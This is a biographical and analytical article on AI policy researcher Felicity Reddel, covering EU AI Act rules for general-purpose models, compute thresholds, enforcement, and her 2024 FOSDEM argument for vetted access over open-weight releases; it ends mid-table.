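# Felicity Reddel: career and work in European AI policy

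## Education and career

Felicity Reddel is an AI policy researcher who has worked in Brussels on how the European Union should govern advanced AI. She trained first in AI and then in policy analysis. At The Future Society (TFS), a non-profit that researches and advises on AI governance, she led work on general-purpose AI while EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. She then joined the foresight team at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. In February 2024, she took part in a public panel on the risks of open-source AI.

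Public information about her career is sparse, and nearly all of it comes from two short biographies. FOSDEM's *Felicity Reddel* (2024) is a speaker's note for an annual conference of open-source software developers in Brussels, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Felicity Reddel* is an undated staff profile. People usually write or approve such biographies themselves, so these are probably reliable about where she worked, but they contain much less about what she did there.

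### Training

Reddel has a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence. Before turning to policy, she interned at the software company Adobe in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers.

She went on to a master's degree in Engineering and Policy Analysis. According to FOSDEM, she contributed to technology policy projects at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior as part of the degree.

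Neither biography gives her universities, the subject of her thesis or the years of her degrees. Delft University of Technology awards a master's with this title. *Computational Reproducibility in Modelling and Simulation Studies* (Low Chew Tung, 2025) is a thesis for that degree on agent-based simulation, a method Reddel also uses. The shared title suggests that she studied at Delft, but no public source confirms it. No published account explains why she moved from deep learning into governance, though her CFG profile mentions that she enjoys problems "at the crossroads of technology and policy".

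### The Future Society and the AI Act

At The Future Society (TFS), Reddel led the Reflection Group on General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models. She also researched the AI Office, the European Commission body that now supervises general-purpose models, and how authorities would enforce the AI Act. Nicolas Miailhe and others founded TFS in 2014 at Harvard's Kennedy School. It works on AI governance in the United States and Europe, and published proposals for the AI Act while the law was being negotiated.

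The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market, and can be integrated into many different systems by other developers. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. "Foundation model" means much the same thing. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example, since one model can run a customer service assistant, a coding tool and a hospital's note-taking software.

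This was a problem for the Commission's draft law of 21 April 2021, which sorted AI systems by intended use, with heavy duties for uses such as hiring, and had no special rules for models without one fixed use. In December 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached political agreement on a text that included such rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

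Reddel's months at TFS can be dated only roughly, but they fall early in this sequence. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in August 2021, so a group with that name must be later. Parliament included an AI Office in its negotiating position in June 2023, and the Commission set one up in January 2024, so research on an "upcoming" AI Office probably dates from 2023 or very early 2024. By the FOSDEM conference of 3 and 4 February 2024, eight weeks after the political agreement, she had left for her next employer. Most of her known work at TFS therefore probably dates from a time when outside advice could still change the text. Her later post covers the years in which the Act took effect.

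### The Centre for Future Generations

Her new employer was then called the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). Steven Schuurman, a technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, conceived it in 2021. It began operating a year later from an office in Rotterdam, according to the organisation's *Our mission*. Devex's *International Center for Future Generations (ICFG)* dates the launch of the Brussels headquarters to September 2023, so Reddel arrived no more than about five months after that, and possibly before it. The organisation took its present name, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), around the end of 2024. It said in its announcement, *Introducing CFG*, that it had grown from a handful of staff to almost 40 experts and fellows in twelve months.

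The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) works on advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. It calls itself a "think-and-do tank", meaning that it publishes research and lobbies for what it recommends. In a job advertisement titled *Public Management Analyst* on the website On Think Tanks, it described its staff as "lobbyists for future generations". CFG reports that all its funding is philanthropic and that it takes no primary funding from governments, companies or political parties.

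Reddel appeared at FOSDEM as a representative of ICFG, in a 45-minute session on reducing the risks of open-source AI models while keeping their benefits. The debate on this subject is largely about open weights. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. Open source in the stricter sense also covers the code and, on some definitions, detailed information about the training data. CPDP, a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, published the same biographical note about her but listed no panel.

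### Her modelling methods

According to the Centre for Future Generations' profile of her, Reddel specialises in computational modelling, using agent-based models and system dynamics for decision-making under deep uncertainty.

An agent-based model simulates individual people or companies. The modeller gives each one characteristics and rules of behaviour, runs the population forward in small time steps, and looks at the resulting pattern. For the University of Amsterdam's *Project Danielius*, researchers simulated people moving around the area near Waterlooplein in the city centre. They fed university timetables, city registries and data from a local primary school into the model. They also watched foot traffic and learned that most students arrive at about 8:56 in the morning. One of the team compared the method to playing The Sims.

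Agent-based modelling is most useful where people differ and the differences affect the result. *The Effectiveness of Policy Pathways on Reducing Meat Consumption in the Netherlands*, a Delft thesis, makes this argument about consumers: a model of this kind can show how a policy affects both single households and the system as a whole. The thesis also notes that policymakers may not understand or accept the technique, a problem it tried to address by involving stakeholders throughout the modelling.

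System dynamics works with totals instead of individuals. The modeller describes a system as stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which are the rates at which they do so. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI regulator has 50 inspectors, hires 20 a year and loses a tenth of its staff each year:

next year's staff = this year's staff + 20 − (0.1 × this year's staff)

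The regulator has 65 inspectors after one year, about 111 after five and about 148 after ten. It is slowly approaching 200, the level at which departures equal hires. A minister who needs 200 inspectors within five years could see from this that the hiring rate is too low. Real models also include feedback loops. For instance, overwork might drive more inspectors to leave, which would increase the workload of those who stay.

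Both kinds of model need numbers that may not be available. In 2003, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, gave the usual definition of deep uncertainty. It exists when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the different outcomes are, or how to value them. Under ordinary risk, an analyst can weight each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the best average. When there are no agreed weights, the analyst can instead test each policy against many possible futures and look for a policy that does tolerably in all of them.

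This example is invented for illustration, including its figures, and is not Reddel's work. A government must decide how large a team to set up for testing AI models, without knowing how fast AI will progress. The table shows each policy's total cost in millions of euros, including spending and the harm that the team fails to prevent. A policy's "regret" is how much more it costs than the best policy for that rate of progress.

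| Policy | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 10 | 35 | 150 | 85 |
| Small team that grows if models pass a set threshold | 20 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Large team from the start | 60 | 60 | 65 | 50 |

The team that grows at a threshold is not the cheapest choice in any column, but it is always within 10 million euros of the cheapest, while each of the other two policies can go badly wrong. Analysts call such an option robust. In *Robust Policies*, Hupkens (2019) looked for options of this kind for the energy transition in Dutch buildings.

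The answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the fast column, the small team wins outright. It also wins on average for someone who puts the chance of fast progress below about 9 per cent and thinks slow and medium progress equally likely. The method cannot determine how fast AI will move, but it shows at what point a disagreement about speed starts to change the decision. This is useful when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

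### Foresight and neurotechnology

In her post at CFG, Reddel applies a less mathematical version of the same idea. Kyosovska and Crichton Miller (2026) describe strategic foresight as exploratory rather than predictive. Analysts first identify what is driving change in the present, then combine those drivers into several plausible futures. They then use "backcasting" to work out which policies would lead to a desired outcome under the constraints of each future. The Brussels think tank CEPS used this method with 21 experts and stakeholders to consider how AI might affect European innovation and labour markets by 2045.

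EU institutions want such work. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *2025 Strategic Foresight Report sets out ‘Resilience 2.0’*, from 2026 the EU's annual foresight reports are to test how different scenarios would affect Europe, whereas earlier reports analysed trends. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, complained in *EESC urges EU to sharpen strategic foresight and prepare for disruptive futures* that the 2025 report stayed too close to existing political trajectories, and asked for stress-tested scenarios.

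The Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) work on advanced AI includes a project with five scenarios for the next decade of general-purpose AI, covering labour markets, geopolitics and society. In a press release on the project, *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis*, CFG called for more technical expertise inside government, more agile policymaking and foresight that feeds directly into decisions. A later CFG brief, *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, concerns the effect of rapid automation on the workforce.

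Foresight staff at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also work well beyond AI. In *Europe’s blind spots*, CFG's technology foresight director, Jakob Graabak, and two foresight fellows recommend ten technologies for EU investment. Their principle is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. They cite the seat belt, which could have saved hundreds of thousands of lives had it arrived with the car. They estimate that the ten technologies could save 220,000 lives a year in the EU and add €460 billion a year to its GDP in 2040. They call these estimates conservative but write that verifying them requires further modelling, so the figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

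Reddel's biographies list no publications, and her role in these projects is unknown. Her role in work on neurotechnology, the other subject in her remit, is also unknown. Neurotechnologies are devices that read from the brain or write to it. Some are medical, such as cochlear implants and deep-brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Others are consumer products, including wearables that use brain waves to infer whether a person is alert or focused.

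According to *Navigating the Neurotechnology Frontier*, by Virginia Mahieu, neurotechnology director at the Centre for Future Generations, the programme aims to anticipate developments, check whether existing EU law can cope with them, and explore options for revising it. Mahieu's main worry is that companies might use brain data to profile people, or that employers might use it to monitor them. She wants lawyers to test the EU's data protection and medical device rules for gaps, because the boundary between medical and consumer devices is blurring. The article also explains why one analyst might cover both AI and neurotechnology. Accessible AI tools let many more people interpret brain signals, and problems such as algorithmic bias could carry over into neurotechnology devices.

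### Her position in late 2026

Reddel's profile at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gives her title as Foresight Analyst, but it is unclear whether she still held the post in late 2026. She does not appear on pages of CFG's staff directory from May, August and October 2026, but each page shows only about ten of the nearly 30 staff. CFG has announced no departure.

By May 2026 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had decided to turn its advanced AI portfolio, which covered part of her field, into an independent foundation called Arq, as it explained in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. Felicity Reddel is a different person from Max Reddel, who directed that programme, co-wrote CFG's reports on a "CERN for AI" and now leads Arq. CFG still lists AI among its subjects and has not published a list of the staff who moved to Arq.

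## Regulating general-purpose AI: the work at The Future Society

At The Future Society (TFS), Reddel led the Reflection Group on General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models and researched how to enforce the AI Act, but her FOSDEM biography gives no details of either. TFS does not appear to have published a list of the group's members or any paper in the group's name, and no known TFS paper names her.

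TFS published on the group's subject while legislators were still negotiating. Its main proposal was the blueprint *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, released on 27 September 2023. The blueprint's web page lists two team members, Nick Moës and Frank Ryan. In December TFS released a memo on compliance costs, with no named authors. Reddel may have contributed to either, since she worked on the same subject at about the same time, but there is no evidence that she did, so the proposals are best credited to the organisation.

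### A law built around uses

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) lists the AI Act's four levels of risk for AI systems as prohibited practices, high risk, limited or transparency risk, and minimal risk. The level depends mostly on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, so before selling it a company must assess whether it complies with the law, arrange for human oversight and prepare extensive technical documentation.

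This works when a product has a single purpose. A company that makes software to read job applications can test it on job applications. But the developer of a large language model doesn't know whether customers will use it to screen applicants, write advertisements or summarise medical notes. The customers know how they will use the model, but they usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model if something is wrong with it.

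*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers designed many of their tools for AI with a single task and that some of the assumptions behind those tools no longer hold. Such rules suit general-purpose models poorly because people can adapt these models to many uses. Good tests for the models are hard to design, and several companies share control over the finished product. The models also raise new legal concerns that involve other stakeholders and kinds of expertise.

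The European Parliament chose to put duties on the developers of foundation models instead of regulating only the products that companies build with them. Article 28b of its June 2023 position would have required every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check its data sources, test the model extensively and run a quality management system. Providers would also have had to register the model in an EU database and keep its documentation for ten years. These duties would have applied to models of any size, including open-source models.

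### The blueprint of September 2023

TFS also wanted developers to have duties in proportion to the risk. It complained that most definitions conflated generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI, and it distinguished general-purpose models from the generative AI systems that companies build on them. Under this scheme, a start-up that builds a chat service on another company's model would have fewer duties than the company that trained the model.

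The Future Society identified seven challenges that arise mostly with general-purpose and generative AI, ranging from generalisation to misuse and the concentration of power. It then proposed three tiers:

| Tier | Providers at the time | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | More than 400 | The smallest set |
| Type-I general-purpose models | About 14 | A larger set, but not all |
| Type-II general-purpose models (cutting-edge) | About 10 | The full list |

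Six companies made both types of model, so about 18 companies in total would have had duties as model developers. Only about ten would have had the heaviest duties, while several hundred smaller businesses would have had light ones.

TFS divided the tiers by the generality of a model's capabilities, which it said predicts "quite well" how risky the model is. This is plausible because a model that can do more things can fail or be misused in more ways, and a flaw in it can spread to more products. But generality has no agreed unit, so TFS proposed training compute as an approximation. Developers know how much compute they use, and they can predict the figure before training starts because compute is one of their largest costs. TFS wanted regulators to update the measure over time until they had something better.

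### What the duties would cost

In its December 2023 memo, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, The Future Society (TFS) examined whether strict duties would be too expensive. TFS based its cost estimate on Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding text then under negotiation, and counted only work that companies were not already doing.

For a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, TFS assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months of internal testing, which would cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. An outside evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management another €360,000. Compliance would therefore cost about €824,000 on top of an investment of €60.7 million, or 1.34 per cent of the combined total. For a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, 10^26 FLOP, compliance would cost about €1.4 million against an investment of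 nearly €2 billion, or 0.07 per cent. The share falls because spending on chips grows in proportion to compute, while the cost of testing grows slowly and the cost of paperwork stays the same.

TFS called these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and their assumption about staff costs is generous. The investment figure includes €41 million for a year of staff, which TFS derived from OpenAI's accounts and applied to models of every size. At 10^24 FLOP, staff costs are about two thirds of the total. If a company spent the same on hardware and energy but only €5 million on staff, compliance would take about 3 per cent of its budget, more than twice TFS's figure. That is still small, so the conclusion seems sound for companies that train models at this scale. The duties might not be cheap for companies that train much smaller models, which Article 28b would also have covered.

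Based on these figures, TFS argued for binding duties starting at 10^24 FLOP, which were stricter than those negotiators were then considering. It counted ten private-sector models above that threshold, from six companies. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered only two models, one from OpenAI and one, which TFS had yet to confirm, from Inflection.

### The threshold in the final Act

Negotiators chose the higher threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

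A model enters the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the law presumes a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Compute is only one of the criteria for that decision.

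A common rule of thumb shows which models the presumption covers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model learns from. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to learn from. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the result is

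6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is more than three times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. The developer of the smaller model would cross the line by training it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The threshold is therefore not a limit on the size of a model, since a small model can cross it with enough training.

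Like the TFS blueprint, the final Act sets heavier duties for the most capable models, identifies those models by their capabilities, and uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. But it has two levels of duties for models and separate rules for the systems built on them, and its compute threshold is ten times higher than the point at which TFS wanted strict duties to begin.

None of this shows that TFS influenced the text, since tiers were a common idea by the autumn of 2023. The Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, circulated its own three-tier proposal before the negotiating session of 24 October, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the final deal to the positions of Parliament and the Council, the Spanish proposals and two earlier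 EU laws on digital companies. In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), TFS urged governments to approve the deal but claimed no credit for it. It praised the two levels of duties and did not repeat its call for a lower threshold.

### Arguments against counting compute

Google, one of the six companies that TFS counted above 10^24 FLOP, opposed compute thresholds in its October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google argued that more compute produces a more capable model only if the architecture, the training algorithm and the data stay the same, but developers keep improving all three. A fixed threshold would miss small models that perform surprisingly well, as Mistral 7B already did, and small models trained on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation.

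Google's second argument was that the amount of compute a developer uses is unrelated to how careful it is. If two developers use the same number of FLOP but only one cleans its data and tests its model for safety, the threshold treats the two models alike even though they are not equally safe. Google preferred to measure what a model can do, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how the factory made them.

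The first argument is strong, and TFS had partly conceded it by calling compute an approximation that regulators should eventually replace. The second is weaker because a threshold determines which developers must do the testing, without certifying that their models are dangerous. In Google's example, it would require the careless developer to do what the careful one already does.

A developer can also work out its training compute from its budget months in advance, whereas a capability evaluation needs a trained model. This is why The Future Society described compute as a practical "ex ante" indicator, meaning one that is available beforehand. Google admitted that evaluations were "very nascent" and that capabilities are not the same as risk. It wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, including which evaluations would decide whether a model was covered. This would have given companies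 a large say in whether the rules applied to them.

The final Act combines the two measures. The legal test is a model's capabilities, and compute serves as a proxy for them, so the Commission can still act on a model below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission also accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or the tools that developers build around them. The weakness of this remedy is that the Commission or its scientific panel must find these models itself, whereas providers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold.

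A newer problem is that developers can now improve results without more training, by letting a model use more compute during inference, when it works on an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference compute. Neither of TFS's 2023 arguments for training compute addresses this problem. Training compute is still easy to predict, but it has become a less complete guide to what a model will be able to do.

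Google also objected in principle to tiers for the underlying technology, which it regarded as a "radical departure" from a risk-based law because risk depends on use. It wanted binding duties only where someone uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. The legal scholar Martin Ebers has criticised the Act's claim to be risk-based for different reasons. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, he argues that the Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible, and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

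TFS considered its tiers risk-based because duties would rise with a model's potential for harm. It disagrees with Google about whether a model can be risky before anyone has chosen a use for it, and TFS has the better argument. Google's view works well for hiring software but badly when someone uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, because no company has deployed the chatbot for that purpose and so none would have a binding duty to test for it. The Centre for Future Generations, Reddel's next employer, gives much the same reason for the EU's decision to regulate the models themselves: systems like ChatGPT have no single intended purpose but could still cause large-scale harm.

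Ebers's complaint about inflexibility is harder to answer. TFS wanted the measure to change over time, and the Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold. But legislators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and *Beyond Training* still listed that figure as in force in September 2026.

### Enforcement

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the new rules as a shift from reacting to AI to governing it in advance, but expresses doubt about whether authorities could enforce them. Reddel had worked on this question at The Future Society before the AI Office existed, though her conclusions are not public.

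Compute figures are readily available to developers, which is why TFS liked the measure, but not to the regulator. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no authority has an independent technical way to verify the compute a developer reports, or to confirm that the developer has disclosed every relevant training run. A developer could also stay below the threshold through distillation, or by splitting a training run across several sites that report separately.

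Under powers that began in August 2026, the AI Office can demand documents from developers and commission independent evaluations of their models, with access to source code. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their global annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, about 200 times what TFS expected a developer to spend on compliance for a model of 10^26 FLOP. A company that believed the Office would use its powers would therefore have little financial reason to avoid complying.

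Outside experts support the Office. The European Parliament Think Tank's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes a scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects for technical expertise, and an advisory forum with members from industry, civil society and academia. *Bounding the Black Box* points out that no major framework, including the AI Act, has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. The experts therefore have no set threshold to judge a model against, and the Office can show that a company did not assess its model much more easily than that the model is too dangerous.

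A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap by setting out how companies can demonstrate compliance. In 2023, Google asked for such a code as an alternative to binding duties on developers. The code instead supplements those duties, and Google signed it. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

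Later amendments have mostly changed other parts of the Act. The EU's Digital Omnibus for AI postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 and the watermarking duties for AI-generated content to December 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still lists 2 August 2025 as the starting date for the general-purpose provisions.

The AI Office planned to start gently. Just before its new powers began, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, while researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use the powers with confidence. According to the same article, the first months of enforcement would help determine whether the Act would hold companies to account or remain largely a set of duties on paper. *Beyond Training* notes that the Act itself has carve-outs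 for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own company. Where these apply, the Office could have little power over a model before its release, however much compute was used to train it.

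## Her case for limits on open-weight AI

The fullest known first-hand account of Reddel's views comes from the FOSDEM panel on 4 February 2024. She argued for restrictions before an audience whose work depends on publishing code freely. About 10,000 people attended the conference that year, according to The Next Web (2024).

According to FOSDEM's *Reducing the risks of open source AI models and optimizing upsides*, Jonathan Claybrough, a software engineer from the European Network for AI Safety, introduced the topic, and the data scientist Stefania Delprete moderated. The other panellist was Alexandra Tsalidis, from the policy team of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The only known transcript was generated automatically and doesn't label the speakers, but their replies to each other identify most of them. Tsalidis, for example, began her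 first answer by saying that Felicity had outlined almost everything.

### The argument

Reddel began by saying that open-sourcing AI can speed up innovation and give more people access to it. But she saw two dangers in open-sourcing increasingly capable models.

The first risk Reddel describes is misuse: someone with bad intentions can take the weights, modify the model and exploit the work of developers who meant no harm. Her examples ranged from scams, online bullying and non-consensual sexual content to harmful substances and cyberattacks. The second risk is loss of control, because once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model, recall it or shut it down.

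Each danger makes the other worse. A company that discovers misuse of a closed model can block the user or correct the model, but if it misjudges the risk of an open release, the mistake is permanent. Reddel's argument therefore holds even if an open model is no more dangerous than a closed one at release.

Claybrough had already explained why open-source developers' standard answer to such worries, that many users will find and fix the faults, works less well for AI. Having a model's weights does not tell anyone how it works. Reddel compared AI models with Linux, the open-source operating system. A contributor who finds a bug in Linux can report it and someone can fix it, but a user whose chatbot tries to talk them into suicide can do little except ask for the model to be retrained. She slightly overstated this, since outsiders can retrain an open model themselves, but their correction does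 not reach the copies that other people already have.

There is good evidence that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on open weights for some of its own research. Yet AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that an open release permanently ends a developer's ability to monitor use, control access and withdraw the model, and that users can remove the safeguards.

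Reddel's argument about misuse is more disputed. *Democratization of AI, Open Source, and AI Auditing* (2024), by a contributor to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, points out that few people have the resources or skill to run a model themselves. Much of the misuse at the time went through ordinary chat interfaces. The objection is fair for harms such as scams and disinformation, where the culprit wants a cheap and easy tool. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where a few skilled people can do great damage and can run their own models. Reddel's case is therefore stronger for these severe harms than for the everyday ones on her list.

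She said that much the same requirements could apply to open and closed models, but that developers who keep the weights to themselves can comply more easily because they can maintain safeguards, notice problems and adjust. She wanted the requirements to focus on the most advanced models and cited the AI Act's tiered approach as an example. Claybrough agreed, and recommended open models for narrow tasks such as classification, where many people can inspect the training data.

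The earlier paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* had already argued that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and AI but might pose extreme risks for some highly capable models.

### "Open" and "democratic"

Reddel also objected that people talk about openness as a Boolean value, either true or false, when a developer can make many things available to different degrees. For instance, a company might publish its code but keep its training data private, or document its tests in detail without releasing the model.

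Others were reaching the same view. Foojay's *State of Open (Source?!) and Free AI* (2024), a report from the same conference room, describes a spectrum from fully closed to fully open systems. Five months later, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) published a document in which experts from AI labs, universities and civil society agreed that treating the release of weights as an ideological debate was no longer accurate. But the two dangers Reddel raises depend almost entirely on the weights. Once those are public, withholding the training data does little to restore control, so the choice that matters most to her argument is still close to yes or no.

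Her second complaint was about "democratising" AI, a phrase she said big technology companies like to use. Democracy means deciding together how to govern a technology. In AI the word usually means handing out access to the weights, after which anyone can do whatever they want. She suggested, half seriously, that "anarchization" might be a better word. (The speaker refers to "Alex", meaning Tsalidis, and continues Reddel's previous answer, so this was very probably Reddel.)

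She was right about the word, but advocates of openness usually mean more than availability. The Hugging Face article, for example, argues that open access decentralises power over AI and lets more voices be heard. People can have more power over a technology without voting on it. Vetted access, Reddel's alternative, is not democratic in her sense either unless the public has a say in how it works.

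### Vetted access

Reddel proposed giving approved researchers from universities and civil society restricted access to models for research and testing. Independent members of the open-source community could also qualify. Many more people could then look for faults in a model without it being released to everyone.

An audience member asked about the opposite danger, that large companies would control powerful AI in secret. Reddel agreed that the centralisation of power was a risk. She said that forcing companies to open-source everything would reduce the secrecy, but that vetted access would better balance risks and benefits.

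Vetted access addresses the worry about secrecy much better than the worry about power. A vetted researcher can report a fault, but the company still decides whether to fix it, who may use the model and what they pay. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, regards openness as the best remedy for concentrated power. In its *Contributions of Open Source to AI* (2024), its representative argues that people benefit when they control the technology they use and can build on it without permission. Foojay reported from FOSDEM that the group's draft definition of open-source AI included the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. Vetted access requires permission, so no version of it could satisfy that definition.

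It also preserves only one of the benefits of open weights. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it without the risk that the provider will change or discontinue it. Letting a university test a closed model provides none of these benefits to a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers. However, the Open Source Initiative draws its evidence of social benefit from ordinary software, and its representative did not discuss what to do about a model that gives serious help to attackers.

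Reddel did not say who would choose the vetted researchers. A developer might exclude its critics, while a government would need criteria that did not simply favour well-known universities. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, still listed a similar question as unresolved in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*: who decides which models can be open?

It is also unclear whether approved researchers would receive the weights themselves. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Users had posted them on several websites within a week, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*, by Reddel's colleague Bengüsu Özcan. This single leak had the same effect as a public release. Letting researchers work only on the developer's computers would be safer, but AISI points out that some safety research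 needs the weights.

Felicity Reddel's employer later developed the idea in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Max Reddel, 2025). The report proposed letting credentialed researchers download model weights, on the model of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check applicants and hold them to security standards. Other users would work in sandboxes, controlled environments where they could experiment without access to the weights. This scheme is more workable than the one Felicity Reddel had time to sketch in 2024, although the downloaded weights could still leak.

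### What she asked of developers

Delprete ended by asking what the open-source community could do for AI safety. Reddel suggested that developers test models for weaknesses, improve existing safety methods or invent new ones, raise awareness of the risks, and change their own norms. She thought changing norms might matter most.

Her example of a safety method was robust watermarking, adding a signal to AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. The EU AI Act's transparency rules have since made machine-readable markings a legal requirement for AI-generated images, video and audio, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Open models make watermarking harder, because someone who runs a private copy can try to remove whatever produces the mark. Özcan and her co-authors accept that people may still get around current techniques, but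 hope that better ones will eventually allow developers to release more capable models safely.

Norms have changed unevenly, and appealing to them has little effect on a company that does not share them. In 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for further safety tests, according to the same report. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, its leading open-weight model of June 2026.

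### Liability and the law

Tsalidis, a lawyer by background, broadly agreed with Reddel but was most worried about responsibility. If someone uses an open model to cause harm, the victim may be unable to find out who is to blame. She said companies disclaim liability in their terms of use while withholding information that other developers need to make the model safe. She also wanted developers to at least know who was using their models, as banks must know their customers.

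She also called the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP relatively decent. An online viewer asked whether there was any reason to be confident that smaller models could not do as much harm. A speaker, apparently Tsalidis again, said no, explaining that the threshold was the lowest that was politically achievable and that a model at 10^24 FLOP could be dangerous too. Reddel endorsed tiers on the panel but did not defend any particular number.

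The Act treats open models much as Reddel recommended. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, according to *Recital 104*, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data.

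To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a licence does not count if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the definition as minimal because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor the practical ability to reproduce the model.

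The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers may still publish the weights, but must first assess and reduce the risks, like other developers of such models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which sets out the exemptions, does not require developers to give vetted researchers access. A separate exclusion covers open-source AI systems rather than models, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it surprisingly limited because it does not apply to prohibited or high-risk systems.

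The law only partly addresses Tsalidis's worry about responsibility. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so someone who does this and republishes the model would not usually have a provider's duties under the Act.

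The threshold causes a bigger problem. The table gives estimates by the research group Epoch AI for three open-weight models and GPT-4, a closed model from 2023. The score is Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
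| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
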